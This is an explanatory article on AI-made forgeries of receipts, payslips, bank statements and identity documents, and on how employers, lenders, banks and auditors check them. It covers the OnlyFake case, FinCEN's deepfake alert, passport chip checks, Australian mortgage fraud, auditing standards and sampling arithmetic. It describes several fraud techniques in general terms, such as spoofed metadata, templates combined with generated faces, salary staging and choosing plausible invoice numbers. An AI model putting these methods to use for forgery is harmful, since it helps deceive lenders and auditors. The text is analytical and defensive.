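American employers could stop collecting many of the receipts that AI makes easy to forge. The IRS requires receipts only for lodging and for other expenses of $75 or more, so a receipt for a $32 lunch is usually the employer's own requirement. The employee still has to record what she spent and why.

The IRS also accepts daily allowances. If the employer pays no more than the federal rate for the destination, the employee doesn't have to prove how much she spent. She still has to account for when, where and why she travelled.

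The UK tax authority, HMRC, sets benchmark rates for meals on qualifying work trips, such as £5 for a trip of at least five hours and £10 for one of at least ten hours. An employer that uses these rates must check that the journey took place but doesn't have to check meal receipts. If it reimburses actual costs instead, it needs evidence of what the employee spent.

British employers also need receipts to recover value-added tax (VAT) on expenses such as employees' meals and hotels. They normally need a VAT invoice, but a simplified invoice is enough for purchases of up to £250. An ordinary till receipt often qualifies as a simplified invoice if it includes the seller's VAT number and the other required details. Card records generally lack those details, so a company that matches every payment could still need the receipts for its VAT return.

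### From a flag to a disciplinary case

When few receipts are fake, most of an image detector's flags can be wrong, so a flag is a reason to ask questions but is rarely enough to discipline someone. Commercial detection software may do better than the models in the GPT-4o receipt test, but an employer can't assume that without knowing the software's false positive rate.

Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can share a cause. If an employee's scanning app sharpens every picture, a detector could wrongly flag all her receipts. Ramp's *Policy Agent* describes a tool that treats repeat violations as a sign of risk. An employer using such a history should find out whether anyone confirmed the earlier violations.

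The Connecticut Employment Law Blog describes a strange-looking receipt for a payment to release a package. Someone at the company posted it online, and commenters judged from the clean fonts and uniform wear that AI had made it. The poster planned to involve HR. But the package's tracking number was valid, and the carrier could have confirmed whether it had charged the fee, which would have been much better evidence than the commenters' opinions about the receipt's appearance.

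The employer needs to establish whether the receipt is false, whether the purchase happened and what the employee intended. AppZen acknowledges that some people use AI to recreate lost receipts. Doing so may still break company rules, as in the Malaysian golf-club case, but it differs from inventing a purchase.

A sensible investigation starts by preserving the original upload and finding out why the software flagged it. The employer can then ask the employee for the original email, a card statement or an explanation before alleging fraud. If the flag came from a provenance mark, an innocent edit may have left it. If the employee used an AI account that the employer pays for, the account's history might show what the employee asked the AI to do, provided the employer can lawfully look at it.

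SAP Concur advises companies to document their decisions and make it easy for employees to appeal or clarify a claim. It warns that mishandled investigations can damage trust and create legal exposure. The Connecticut Employment Law Blog recommends amending policies that mention only "altered" or "falsified" receipts so that they clearly cover synthetic ones and say that submitting a fabricated receipt can lead to dismissal. These changes make the rule and the penalty clear to employees, but don't help prove that a particular receipt is fabricated.

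The legal standard for dismissal depends on the country and the employment contract. When a British employee claims unfair dismissal for misconduct, a tribunal normally asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and carried out a reasonable investigation. The employer doesn't have to prove fraud to a criminal standard, but a software score that nobody followed up would be weak support for a dismissal. In the United States, employers can dismiss most private-sector employees without meeting that test, although contracts and discrimination law still impose limits. An American employer that dismisses someone over a false alarm may therefore face no claim, and the employee may have no formal way to show that the receipt was real.

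## Bank statements, payslips and identity documents

A false payslip or bank statement can help someone borrow several hundred thousand dollars, whereas a false receipt typically gains an employee about $100. Mortgage lenders use payslips, bank statements and tax returns as their main evidence of what an applicant can afford, as PYMNTS explains in *AI Cracked the Mortgage Verification System*. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges ask for an identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, when someone opens an account. This "know your customer" (KYC) check is meant to make it harder to launder money under a false name.

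Suppose an applicant earns $90,000 a year and a mortgage lender will lend her five times her income. A false payslip showing $130,000 raises her limit from $450,000 to $650,000. The extra $200,000 equals the value of about 2,000 of the AI-generated receipts that AppZen found. But she has to repay it, and if she keeps up the repayments, the lender may lose nothing and never discover the false payslip. The lender loses money if she defaults and the home sells for less than she owes.

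Mortgage fraud involves enough money that spending days forging one document was worthwhile even before AI. Cheap models therefore change its economics less than those of fake lunch receipts. Their larger effect on mortgage fraud is to let people commit it without forgery skills or a contact who has them.

### OnlyFake

OnlyFake is the best-documented seller of false identity documents in the AI era. The website became widely known in February 2024 through 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. For $15, a customer could enter any name, address and date of birth and get a picture of a driving licence or passport, apparently lying on a carpet or a desk. 404 Media used one of the pictures to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. OnlyFake also changed the files' metadata to make them seem to come from a smartphone at a particular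 location (PetaPixel, *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included*, 2024), so a metadata check like Ramp's would have found nothing wrong.

The site used AI for only part of the work, though it advertised "neural networks". Its Ukrainian founder, Yuriy Nazarenko, started by editing passport scans by hand, and a good one could take him a week. He then made templates and built a website to fill them in, and added generative AI only later, according to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, an interview with him (Cox, 2026). *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian account (Antipov, 2026), adds that the AI generated faces and backgrounds. Nazarenko based the templates on real documents and paid people on Telegram for good scans.

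That division of labour matched what models could do at the time. *New generation fake documents* (2024), from GARP, an association of risk managers, reported that nobody could yet generate a whole document from one prompt, but that a model could produce a portrait, a signature or the texture of crumpled paper.

404 Media noted that OnlyFake went offline after the first report, but it must have come back, because FBI agents began buying documents from it in May 2024. They obtained false American passports, driving licences and a Social Security card. According to Antipov, a group of United Nations experts had written to Nazarenko that February to say that North Korean IT workers were using his documents to get jobs under false names. Nazarenko refused to give the experts the information they wanted.

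Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents. In *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the number of documents at 10,000 or more and called the charges among the first ever for digital fake IDs. The announcement doesn't mention AI, and the offence doesn't require its use.

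The prosecutors' total of 10,000 documents is probably far too low. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds from the site, which at $15 each would be 80,000 documents, or more if many customers got the bulk discount. OnlyFake's boast of up to 20,000 documents a day seems just as doubtful as a guide to sales, since at that rate it could reach the prosecutors' total in half a day.

The offence carried a maximum of 15 years in prison. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced Nazarenko to time served, which was a year, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Immigration authorities held him for two more months before the United States deported him in August. By November he was living in Asia and working on an app for finding social events, and imitators of OnlyFake were still in business.

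### What the US Treasury told banks to look for

In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published an alert on deepfake media. The alert was based partly on the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file when they think a customer may be breaking the law (FinCEN, 2024). Since 2023, more of those reports had described suspected deepfakes, often false identity documents for opening accounts. Some criminals succeeded in opening accounts and used them to collect the proceeds of cheque fraud, loan fraud and online scams.

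Few of the warning signs in the alert require a banker to spot a flaw in a picture. The signs include a photo that looks altered, a photo of someone much older or younger than the stated date of birth would suggest, and identity documents that contradict each other. FinCEN also suggests a reverse image search, because the face on a false licence may match one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

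The customer's behavior can also suggest fraud. During a live video check, a fraudster may complain of repeated technical glitches, ask to switch to another communication method, or use webcam software that plays a recording. After the account opens, warning signs include logins from an unexpected location, several accounts that seem to act together, and money that leaves as soon as it arrives, especially to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges. FinCEN stresses that no single sign proves fraud.

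The alert also reports that banks often found the false documents by rechecking the customer's account-opening file after the account was already in use. The customer's behaviour had presumably prompted the recheck, so accounts that criminals used more carefully may be missing from FinCEN's evidence.

FinCEN asked banks to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in their suspicious activity reports, in the field for notes to the agency and the description of the case. The term makes related reports easy to find. Counting them would measure only how often banks suspected a deepfake, so it would miss any that banks didn't recognise.

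In May 2026, Australia's financial-crime agency, AUSTRAC, named AI-enabled identity fraud as a fast-moving threat in updates to its national risk assessments, according to Chmiel's *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers* (2026).

### Whether models can forge an identity document

OnlyFake's success at OKX seems to contradict Vinogradov's finding that image models can't forge a convincing identity document. He tried generating whole documents, placing templates on new backgrounds, and changing portraits and text. The results had unstable lettering and textures that were too smooth.

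The two results are compatible because the forgeries were tested differently. Vinogradov inspected his images as a document examiner would, while OKX only had to decide whether to accept an upload. OnlyFake also didn't need a model to reproduce a passport's lettering, because it started from scans of real passports and used AI only for the face and the carpet. So even if a model can't generate a whole convincing document, a bank is still vulnerable to someone who adds a few generated parts to a good template. Vinogradov also ran his tests before GPT-Image-2 came out.

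*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) reviewed 53 publications on forged identity documents and tested publicly available AI models on pictures of synthetic identity cards from a collection the models had not trained on. Even the strongest model, set up to prioritize security, accepted more than a quarter of the fakes as genuine. If four exchanges each missed a quarter of fakes, and their mistakes were independent, a forger who tried all four would have a 68% chance of getting at least one account. The four attempts would cost $60 at OnlyFake's prices.

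Commercial identity checks may do better than the public models in this test. The survey supports Vinogradov on one point, since image models often produced unstable lettering when they edited text in non-Latin scripts, so a fake Indian identity card may be easier to spot than a fake Californian licence. Das and colleagues still conclude that a system needing high assurance should not rely on visual inspection alone.

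### What a photo leaves out, and what a chip adds

Governments put most of their effort into security features that work when an official has the identity document in hand. Some inks glow only under ultraviolet light. Raised print and special plastics feel different from ordinary print and plastic. A hologram changes as the card tilts, and microprinting becomes legible under a magnifying glass.

An uploaded photo of a passport loses nearly all of the document's physical security features. It doesn't show marks that are visible only under ultraviolet light, raised printing can't be felt, and the hologram appears from only one angle. The microprinting usually blurs into a line. A forger therefore only needs to make an image that looks like a phone photo of a passport. The codes at the bottom of a passport don't help much, because their check digits follow a published formula that a forger can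 also use.

A live video gives the bank more to examine, because the bank can ask the customer to tilt the card. It also makes an injection attack harder, though not impossible. In an injection attack, the forger feeds a prepared image or video into the bank's system in place of the camera's picture. The webcam software described in FinCEN's alert does this.

Reading the chip in a modern passport is a much stronger check. The chip stores the printed details, the photo and a digital signature from the country that issued the passport. The customer holds the passport against a phone, an app reads the chip, and software checks the signature using a public key from that country. If anyone has changed even one letter of the name, the check fails. An image model can't forge a new signature, because that requires a secret key that only the issuing authority has. Many chips also contain their own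 secret key, which never leaves the chip, so the app can tell the original chip from a copy of its data.

The signature proves that the government issued those details, but not that the person holding the phone is the owner. The bank still has to compare a live face with the photo on the chip, and deepfakes may defeat that comparison. Das and colleagues also describe relay attacks, in which a criminal passes messages between the bank's reader and a genuine chip somewhere else. Reading a chip also requires a suitable device, and many driving licences have no chip.

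Bank statements and payslips are ordinary PDFs or printouts with no chips or holograms, so a lender that wants similar assurance has to look beyond the document.

### What happened in Australian lending

In February 2026 Australia's largest lender, the Commonwealth Bank, told police and regulators about suspected mortgage fraud of around A$1 billion. According to an *Australian Financial Review* report reproduced by Media Dragon (2026), a blog that reposts news articles, the suspected fraud involved false income statements made with the help of AI, along with draft tax returns and shell companies. The bank referred two mortgage brokers and a number of accountants to police.

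AUSTRAC then looked for the same patterns at nine other large lenders. In *CEO speech AFIA Risk Summit*, its chief executive described the result as recurring behaviour across the market, not a single scheme or network. In August the agency announced that it had found suspect loans potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on Sydney properties. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* lists inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs and businesses that investigators couldn't verify. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared in many of the applications.

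These sums are the value of the suspect loans, not the banks' losses. The announcement doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't show how many of the false documents were AI-generated. Prosecutions won't settle this either, because fraud charges depend on the deception, whatever tool was used. In November police brought fresh charges against an alleged network, claiming that its fraudulent mortgages helped pay for property and gold (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges*).

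Richard Atkinson, who leads fraud and identity work at the credit bureau Experian in Australia and New Zealand, told Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, that finding false payslips and bank statements by manual review was "nearing on impossible". He linked a clear rise in the quality of the fakes to the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro image model in November 2025, and said mortgages and vehicle finance were most exposed.

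Experian sells other ways of verifying income, so it benefits if lenders stop trusting documents. But the freelance loan reviewers caught few of the altered files, which is consistent with Atkinson's view.

Christa Malkin of AFG, a company that connects mortgage brokers with lenders, is more hopeful. *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* (Martin, 2026) reports her view that errors in the details usually expose altered documents. The running balance may not add up, the spacing may shift down the page, or the salary on the bank statement may differ from the payslip. Checking for these errors is useful when someone has changed an amount, but it would do little to catch someone who changed only the name.

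Estimates of how many applicants use AI are as hard to interpret as the surveys on receipts. Martin cites a survey of 1,018 Australians in which 18% had used AI on home loan paperwork and 10% had used it to create or alter a bank statement. Malkin and Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group, another brokers' group, pointed out that using AI might only mean tidying a cover letter. That is a less convincing explanation for bank statements, which an honest applicant has little reason to alter. Equifax's *Underwriting with certainty* reports that by May 2025, 68% of the attempted fraud in its identity-checking data involved digitally generated or edited material. This figure includes ordinary editing, and it is a share of attempted fraud, not of applications.

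### Getting the fact from its source

Buchanan and Malkin both want brokers to use source verification, which means getting information from the bank, employer or tax office that holds the record rather than from a document the applicant provides. Auditors do something similar when they write directly to a client's bank.

In open banking, the lender sends the applicant to her own bank's login page, where she signs in and agrees to share her transactions. The bank then sends them straight to the lender. She can refuse to share them, but she can't change a $7,500 deposit to $10,800, because she never handles the file.

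Payroll checks work in much the same way. With the applicant's consent, a verification service asks the employer, or its payroll company, whether she works there and what she earns. This exposes payslips generated with an image model. It also helps with a trick Buchanan described, in which fraudsters subscribe to real payroll software and use it to produce perfectly formatted payslips with false information. Forensic tests would find no altered pixels in such a payslip, but comparing it with bank and tax records might reveal the fraud.

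Tax records are especially useful for checking the income of self-employed people, who have no employer to confirm it. Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026) reports that Australian banks want the tax office's income data added to the Consumer Data Right, the law behind open banking there, and that a Senate committee supported the idea in 2026. The banking association's chief executive called this data "a single, trusted source of truth" for income, which overstates its reliability because self-employed people supply the figures on their own tax returns. But inflating those figures for a lender would normally mean paying more tax.

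### Who can't be checked this way

Some honest applicants have no record for a lender to fetch. They may get their wages in cash, have recently arrived from another country, or work for a small employer that no verification service covers. A newly self-employed plumber may earn well but not yet have a tax return to prove it.

British lenders often compare an applicant's stated income with data on the money going through their current account. Watson (2025), in *Enhancing Credit Accessibility through TransUnion's Income Model*, acknowledges that some applicants have too little data for this check. TransUnion, a credit bureau, built a model that estimates income for more of these applicants. Such an estimate can show that a claimed salary is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the payments.

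Mortgage Soup's *Experian partners with Sikoia to automate income and employment verification* describes another fallback, software that reads payslips, tax returns and bank statements when a lender can't get live data from payroll systems, the tax authority or open banking. Applicants without live data can still get loans this way, but forgers can also use it to avoid the stronger check against that data.

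Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom ten have forged their documents and another 90 are honest but have no live data. If all ten forgers claim that their bank's connection doesn't work, the lender will receive documents from 100 people, 10% of whom will be forgers, compared with 1% of all applicants. The lender should therefore examine those 100 much more closely. Most of the people who face this extra scrutiny will be the 90 honest applicants, who had no alternative to sending documents, while the other 900 get a quick decision.

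### What still gets through

Source verification confirms that a record exists, so it can miss frauds that create real records. In salary staging, an accomplice pays money into the applicant's account every month and labels it as wages, and the applicant secretly returns it. Open banking will report those deposits accurately. Malkin warned that such data "confirms the numbers are real, not that the story behind them is complete".

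A complicit employer can back up a false income claim more fully. Suppose a friend's company pays the applicant $8,000 a month for three months and tells anyone who phones that she works there. To pass a check against tax records as well, the company has to report the wages and someone has to pay the tax, which might be $2,000 a month. The scheme then costs $6,000, or $24,000 if the lender wants a full year of records, while a false payslip costs a few cents. Paying $6,000 may still be worthwhile to borrow an extra $200,000, but the scheme also requires planning and an accomplice who could later talk to police.

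Identity checks have a similar gap. A money mule is someone who lets criminals move money through their bank account, sometimes for a fee. The mule can open the account with a genuine passport and pass the chip and video face checks, because every detail is true except the purpose of the account. The bank's best chance of catching the mule is to watch later transactions for the patterns in FinCEN's alert.

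People inside the lending business can also defeat the checks. An employee who can record a check as complete, or accept a document when live data is available, doesn't need a convincing forgery. *Mortgage fraud*, by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, warns that a single malicious insider can do significant damage. In May 2026 police charged a former broker and a former banker over an alleged fraud and money-laundering syndicate.

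## What auditing standards ask of an auditor who is handed a document

External auditors follow published standards that govern how far they may trust a document and what they must do when it looks wrong. Most countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or national versions of them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the ISAs and is revising several. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the PCAOB's standards, and auditors of most other companies follow those of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

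Suppose an auditor selects a $60,000 consulting fee from a company's ledger. The finance department emails a PDF of the consultancy's invoice, and the name, date and amount match the ledger. For many years, all of these standards required auditors to consider whether such an invoice was reliable evidence. But auditors didn't have to find out whether the consultancy had issued it unless something suggested that it hadn't.

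### The presumption of genuineness

The international version of this rule appeared in both ISA 200, on the overall aims of an audit, and ISA 240, on fraud. Unless there was reason to believe the contrary, "the auditor may accept records and documents as genuine" (quoted in the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, 2025). ISA 200 also states that auditors are neither trained nor expected to be experts in authenticating documents.

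The presumption covers only whether the document is genuine. ISA 500, on audit evidence, separately requires the auditor to consider whether the information in it is relevant and reliable. A genuine $60,000 invoice for "services rendered" would still be weak evidence of what the company bought.

Auditors also look for misstatements that are material, meaning large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Most fake expense receipts are far too small to be material. AppZen found an average of $851 in AI-generated receipts per company, too little to change an auditor's opinion of a large company's accounts.

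The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the IAASB's text, warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by employees, because managers can manipulate the records and override controls. For example, a finance director who sends the auditor a consultancy's invoice may have forged it.

### The American rules

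Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authentication, although the standard lacks the international standards' sentence about accepting records as genuine. If conditions suggest that a document is not authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling the auditor, the auditor must change or add to the planned procedures and consider what the problem means for the rest of the audit. AS 2401, the PCAOB's fraud standard, states that an audit rarely involves authenticating documents.

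The AICPA's fraud standard contains a presumption that documents are genuine, much like the international standard. The AICPA's evidence standard, SAS 142, which applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2022, lists authenticity among the attributes that make information reliable, along with accuracy, completeness and freedom from management bias.

In June 2024 the PCAOB added a more demanding rule for information that a company receives electronically from an outside source and then gives to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received and stored it. The auditor must also test either whether the company changed the information or the company's controls over it. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the 2026 audit is the first it covers for most listed American companies.

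This rule would help with the $60,000 invoice if the finance director had taken a genuine bill for $6,000 and added a zero. The auditor could compare the PDF with the file attached to the consultancy's original email. If the director had invented the whole invoice, the auditor would find no such email and ought to be suspicious. But the director could forge an email too, and testing controls won't help much if the forger can bypass them.

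### How the standards rank evidence

Both the PCAOB's AS 1105 and the existing ISA 500 rank evidence by its source and how the auditor obtains it. ISA 500 also ranks documents above spoken statements. These rankings are rules of thumb with exceptions, and easy forgery may weaken the reasoning behind each of them.

| Ranking | Reason for it | If forgery is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| An outside source above the company | The outsider usually has no stake in the result | Holds only if the auditor knows that the outsider supplied the information |
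| Evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly | Nobody else can change it on the way | Holds |
| Company records with good controls above those without | Controls prevent or catch errors and changes | Holds if the controls don't depend on someone recognising a fake |
| A document above a spoken statement | A document is harder to invent and easier to check later | Much weaker for documents that the company hands over |
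| An original above a copy | Copying can hide an alteration | Holds only if the original has something that a forger can't reproduce |

The consultancy is an outside source, but its invoice reached the auditor through the finance department. An auditor who calls the invoice external evidence is therefore assuming that it is genuine. The letterhead and layout gave some support to that assumption when forgery took skill, but they now give very little, so the auditor needs to know who handled the file.

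The preference for originals came from paper documents, where a photocopy could hide correction fluid or a pasted number that would be visible on the original. An exact copy of a PDF invoice is as good as the first file, and a model can also produce a false invoice that has never been altered. An original is still better if it has the issuer's digital signature, like the one on a passport chip. A native PDF is also somewhat better than a screenshot, because it keeps its editing history.

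A spoken answer can be better evidence than a document, although documents usually rank higher. If the auditor finds the consultancy's phone number independently and its accounts department says it billed $60,000, that answer is better evidence than a PDF from the finance director, because it comes directly from outside the company and the PDF may have been created inside it. The auditor would still want the answer in writing.

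AI-generated documents have the least effect on evidence the auditor obtains directly. An auditor who visits a warehouse and counts the stock doesn't need the company to supply a document about it, and an image model can't create physical stock. A dishonest company may still choose what the auditor sees, and someone may impersonate an outside source.

### What the revised fraud standard changes

The IAASB approved the revised ISA 240 in March 2025 by 16 votes to none. The new standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so a company whose year starts in January will first be audited under it for 2027. The version from Australia's auditing standards board has the same start date (AUASB, 2025).

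The revision removes the sentence about accepting documents as genuine, but it still requires the auditor to investigate further if conditions during the audit lead the auditor to believe that a document may not be authentic.

The removal matters less than it appears to, because the guidance states that auditors don't have to carry out procedures specifically designed to find signs of forgery. Under both versions, an auditor who reads the consultancy's invoice and notices nothing wrong has no specific duty to authenticate it, but still has a general duty to consider whether evidence is reliable.

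The revised guidance explains authenticity more fully. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, an auditor may consider whether the source produced or provided the information and had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has inappropriately altered it. This would cover both a wholly synthetic invoice and a genuine one with an altered total.

The guidance also lists ten examples of warning signs, four of which an auditor might notice by looking at one document: unexplained alterations, an unexpected address or logo, an unusual style or font, and missing information. AI has weakened these four signs the most, because a forger who uses AI to edit a genuine invoice can keep its logo, layout and fonts.

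Three more signs require a comparison with other records: duplicate or out-of-order serial numbers, unusual invoice references and a change of authorised signatory. Suppose the consultancy's genuine invoices were numbered 1041 in March and 1063 in June. A forged April invoice numbered 2210 would stand out, but a forger in the finance department could look at the genuine invoices and choose 1049. The consultancy may have sent the real invoice 1049 to another client, but the auditor can't see that from the company's files.

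Two more signs concern the content, such as a strange price or a purchase that makes no sense for the business. Image models do little to help a forger avoid these signs, and an auditor who knows the company well may notice, for example, that it had no reason to hire consultants that month. The last sign is metadata showing that the file was edited after the document was supposedly final. This can catch a careless forger, but OnlyFake was already changing the metadata of its pictures of fake IDs in 2024.

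Under the guidance, an auditor who becomes suspicious can, among other things, ask management, confirm with the third party, hire an expert or use software that tests authenticity. Asking management is weakest when a manager may be the forger, although the auditor must investigate if people give inconsistent answers. Detection software can also mislead, as in the tests described earlier, where one leading detector flagged genuine digital documents more often than edited ones. Confirming with the third party is usually the best choice because it doesn't depend on how good the forgery looks.

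Other changes in the revision may matter more than the deleted sentence. Auditors must design their response to fraud risks without favouring evidence that supports management's claims. The partner in charge must ensure the team has the right skills, which may include forensic skills such as assessing authenticity. The standard also states that procedures that work well for finding errors may not find fraud. Vouching, for example, may not expose an invoice forged to support a ledger entry, because the invoice will match the entry.

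The revised standard's guidance on authenticity does not mention AI. The AUASB reports that the international board decided against technology-specific requirements in its standards on evidence, partly so that the rules would stay current as technology changes. An AI-generated invoice therefore falls under the same rules as one made in a photo editor. This approach is sensible for the requirements, but the list of warning signs would be more useful with a note that a document with none of them may still be false.

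### The draft standard on audit evidence

The revision of ISA 500 could change more of an auditor's daily work. The IAASB published a first draft in 2022 and later paused the project to widen its scope. In June 2026 it unanimously approved a new draft, along with drafts of ISA 330 (how auditors respond to risks) and ISA 520 (analytical procedures). The consultation is open to auditors, investors and other users of accounts (IAASB, 2026) and closes on 15 December 2026.

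One dispute has been over whether auditors who consider a document's authenticity must also perform procedures to check it. In its comments on the first draft, KPMG (2023), one of the largest audit firms, argued that auditors should consider the source of information and qualities such as authenticity, then use their judgement about which procedures, "if any", were necessary. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the new draft would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information rather than just consider it. They would do this by testing the controls that make it reliable or by performing other procedures.

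The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors decide which of these are significant for the purpose of each procedure and don't have to work through the rest.

The authenticity of the $60,000 invoice should be significant if the auditor wants to know whether the company really bought any consulting, because the invoice is the main evidence of the purchase and would be worthless if false. Authenticity might matter less if the auditor already had good evidence of the purchase and was using the invoice only to check whether the cost belonged in December or January.

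According to an AUASB board paper, the drafters had removed from the March 2026 version a sentence telling auditors that they need not consider the authenticity of every record. By August they had restored this reassurance. Under the published draft, as the AUASB summarises it, auditors need not consider whether each individual document is authentic.

The same package would remove the presumption of genuineness from ISA 200, the standard on the overall aims of an audit. The IAASB left it there when it revised ISA 240, the fraud standard, because it was considering the same question in its evidence project. ISA 200 will therefore still contain the presumption for audits of years that begin after 15 December 2026, although ISA 240 no longer will.

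This inconsistency could last for years. The IAASB aims to issue its final evidence standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), and proposes that they take effect at least 18 months later. They are therefore unlikely to apply before the middle of 2029, and a company whose financial year starts in January would probably first be audited under them for 2030. New Zealand's standard setter expects to adopt the final versions with limited changes, according to XRB's *Audit evidence and risk response* (2026).

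The draft ISA 330 would also let auditors rely more on a company's controls. At present, an auditor must directly test every material type of transaction or balance, even if the risk looks low. The draft would drop this requirement and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone where the risk is neither significant nor near the high end. AUASB staff warned that risk assessments can be wrong and controls can fail, and noted that the PCAOB still requires direct testing of material items in low-risk areas.

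Whether relying on controls helps against forgery depends on the controls. If a company pays a supplier only after checking its bank details and confirming that the goods arrived, those controls may be better evidence than any invoice. But if the control is a manager approving a receipt after looking at a picture of it, an auditor could find that the manager did this correctly every time even though half the receipts were false.

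### False documents that reached auditors

The Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB, notes that some major recent scandals involved auditors failing to deal properly with falsified documents (PIOB, 2026). It believes these scandals have led people to expect audits to include some check for this risk. It argues for changing the rules without mentioning AI.

An AI-generated document could easily pass through an audit without becoming a known case. An auditor who accepts a false invoice has no reason to report it. If the fraud is discovered later, investigators need to establish that the invoice was false and who used it, but they may not need to find out which software made it.

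Auditors will also rarely examine small fakes. Suppose a company has 40,000 expense entries, of which 20 have AI-generated receipts, and its auditor vouches 100 entries at random. The auditor has only about a 5% chance of drawing any of the 20. AppZen's findings make it very likely that some AI-generated receipts have ended up in audited ledgers, but they don't show whether an auditor has ever looked at one and accepted it.

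### Whether to keep the presumption

The consultation on ISA 240 drew 89 responses, which were sharply divided on document authenticity. According to the IAASB, accounting firms and professional bodies generally wanted to keep the presumption that documents are genuine. They called it foundational and worried that removing it would seem to expand auditors' duties. Regulators generally thought the board had not gone far enough and wanted the presumption removed from ISA 200 as well.

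The profession was not unanimous. CPA Australia (2021), an accountants' body, had earlier said the sentence might reduce auditors' scepticism and suggested revising it.

The firms have a good argument that authenticating every document would cost too much. Suppose an audit team reads 2,000 documents and needs 30 minutes to authenticate each one with its issuer. The client would have to pay for 1,000 hours of work, and nearly all of the documents would turn out to be genuine. Some issuers would not reply, which would leave the auditor with doubts about honest transactions.

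Auditors also lack an investigator's powers to search an office, seize a computer or compel someone to answer questions. The IAASB rejected a proposal that auditors should adopt a "suspicious mindset" because it accepted that an audit differs from a forensic investigation. But it also rejected some respondents' view that auditors have no responsibility for detecting fraud, since auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that fraud has not materially distorted the accounts.

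The case for keeping the presumption that documents are genuine also depends on forgery being rare and difficult. Forgery may well still be rare. If one invoice in 1,000 is false, an auditor who trusts every invoice is right about 99.9% of them. But the false ones will be concentrated in companies whose managers are committing fraud, where an auditor's mistake does the most harm.

The revised ISA 240 gives the example of an employee who embezzles money through fictitious purchases of stock, using false purchase orders, shipping documents and supplier invoices. Forging three documents that agreed with one another used to be much harder than forging one. A language model can now write all three with the same quantities, prices and dates, so a match is weaker evidence than before that the documents are genuine.

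Easy forgery also undermines the exception to the presumption. An auditor may trust a document unless there is a reason not to, which worked reasonably well while most forgeries contained mistakes a careful reader could find. The loan reviewers described earlier found none of the alterations in the 31 files without contradictions. A rule that requires the auditor to investigate only after noticing a problem gives no protection against files like these.

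The regulators are therefore right that the presumption encourages too much trust, but deleting it will achieve little unless auditors also check some documents that look normal. They could do this without turning every audit into an investigation. Auditors already look hardest at large items and those with a high risk of fraud, and they could choose which documents to authenticate in the same way. If the team in the example authenticated only the 50 most important documents, the work would take 25 hours instead of 1,000. The $60,000 consulting invoice would be a good candidate, because consulting leaves no goods to count and the invoice may be the only evidence that anyone did the work.

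## What cheap forgery does to audit sampling

An auditor who authenticates the 50 most important documents still has to judge thousands of smaller entries from a sample. The usual method for setting the sample size assumes that the auditor will recognise any false item in the sample. If forgeries look genuine, the sample gives much less assurance than the auditor thinks, and a larger sample may not help.

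### How many entries to draw

Suppose 1,200 of a company's 40,000 expense entries, or 3%, are false. One entry drawn at random has a 97% chance of being genuine. The chance that two are both genuine is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, and the chance that all are genuine keeps shrinking as the auditor draws more.

Let p be the share of false entries, n the number drawn, and β the risk the auditor will accept of drawing no false entry at all. The chance of n genuine entries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

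n = ln β / ln(1 − p)

For p = 3% and β = 5%, n is 98.4, so the auditor draws 99 entries. If at least 3% of the ledger's entries are false, the sample will include at least one of them at least 95% of the time. The size of the ledger hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 99 entries would also be enough for a ledger of 400,000.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, gives a similar example. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. The formula gives a 4.6% chance that a control failing exactly 5% of the time would produce 60 clean items in a row.

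Finding one false entry doesn't show that the rate is above 3%. If only 0.5% of the ledger's entries were false, a sample of 99 would include at least one of them 39% of the time. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* warns against inferring a high rate this way when the same kind of calculation is used for animal diseases.

The formula also uses the number of entries, not their value. Twelve invented consulting invoices of $60,000 each would total $720,000 but make up only 0.03% of the 40,000 entries. The auditor would have to draw 9,985 entries to have a 95% chance of including one. Under the standard, auditors should therefore examine every item that is too important to risk missing, and sample from the rest.

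### When the auditor can miss a forgery

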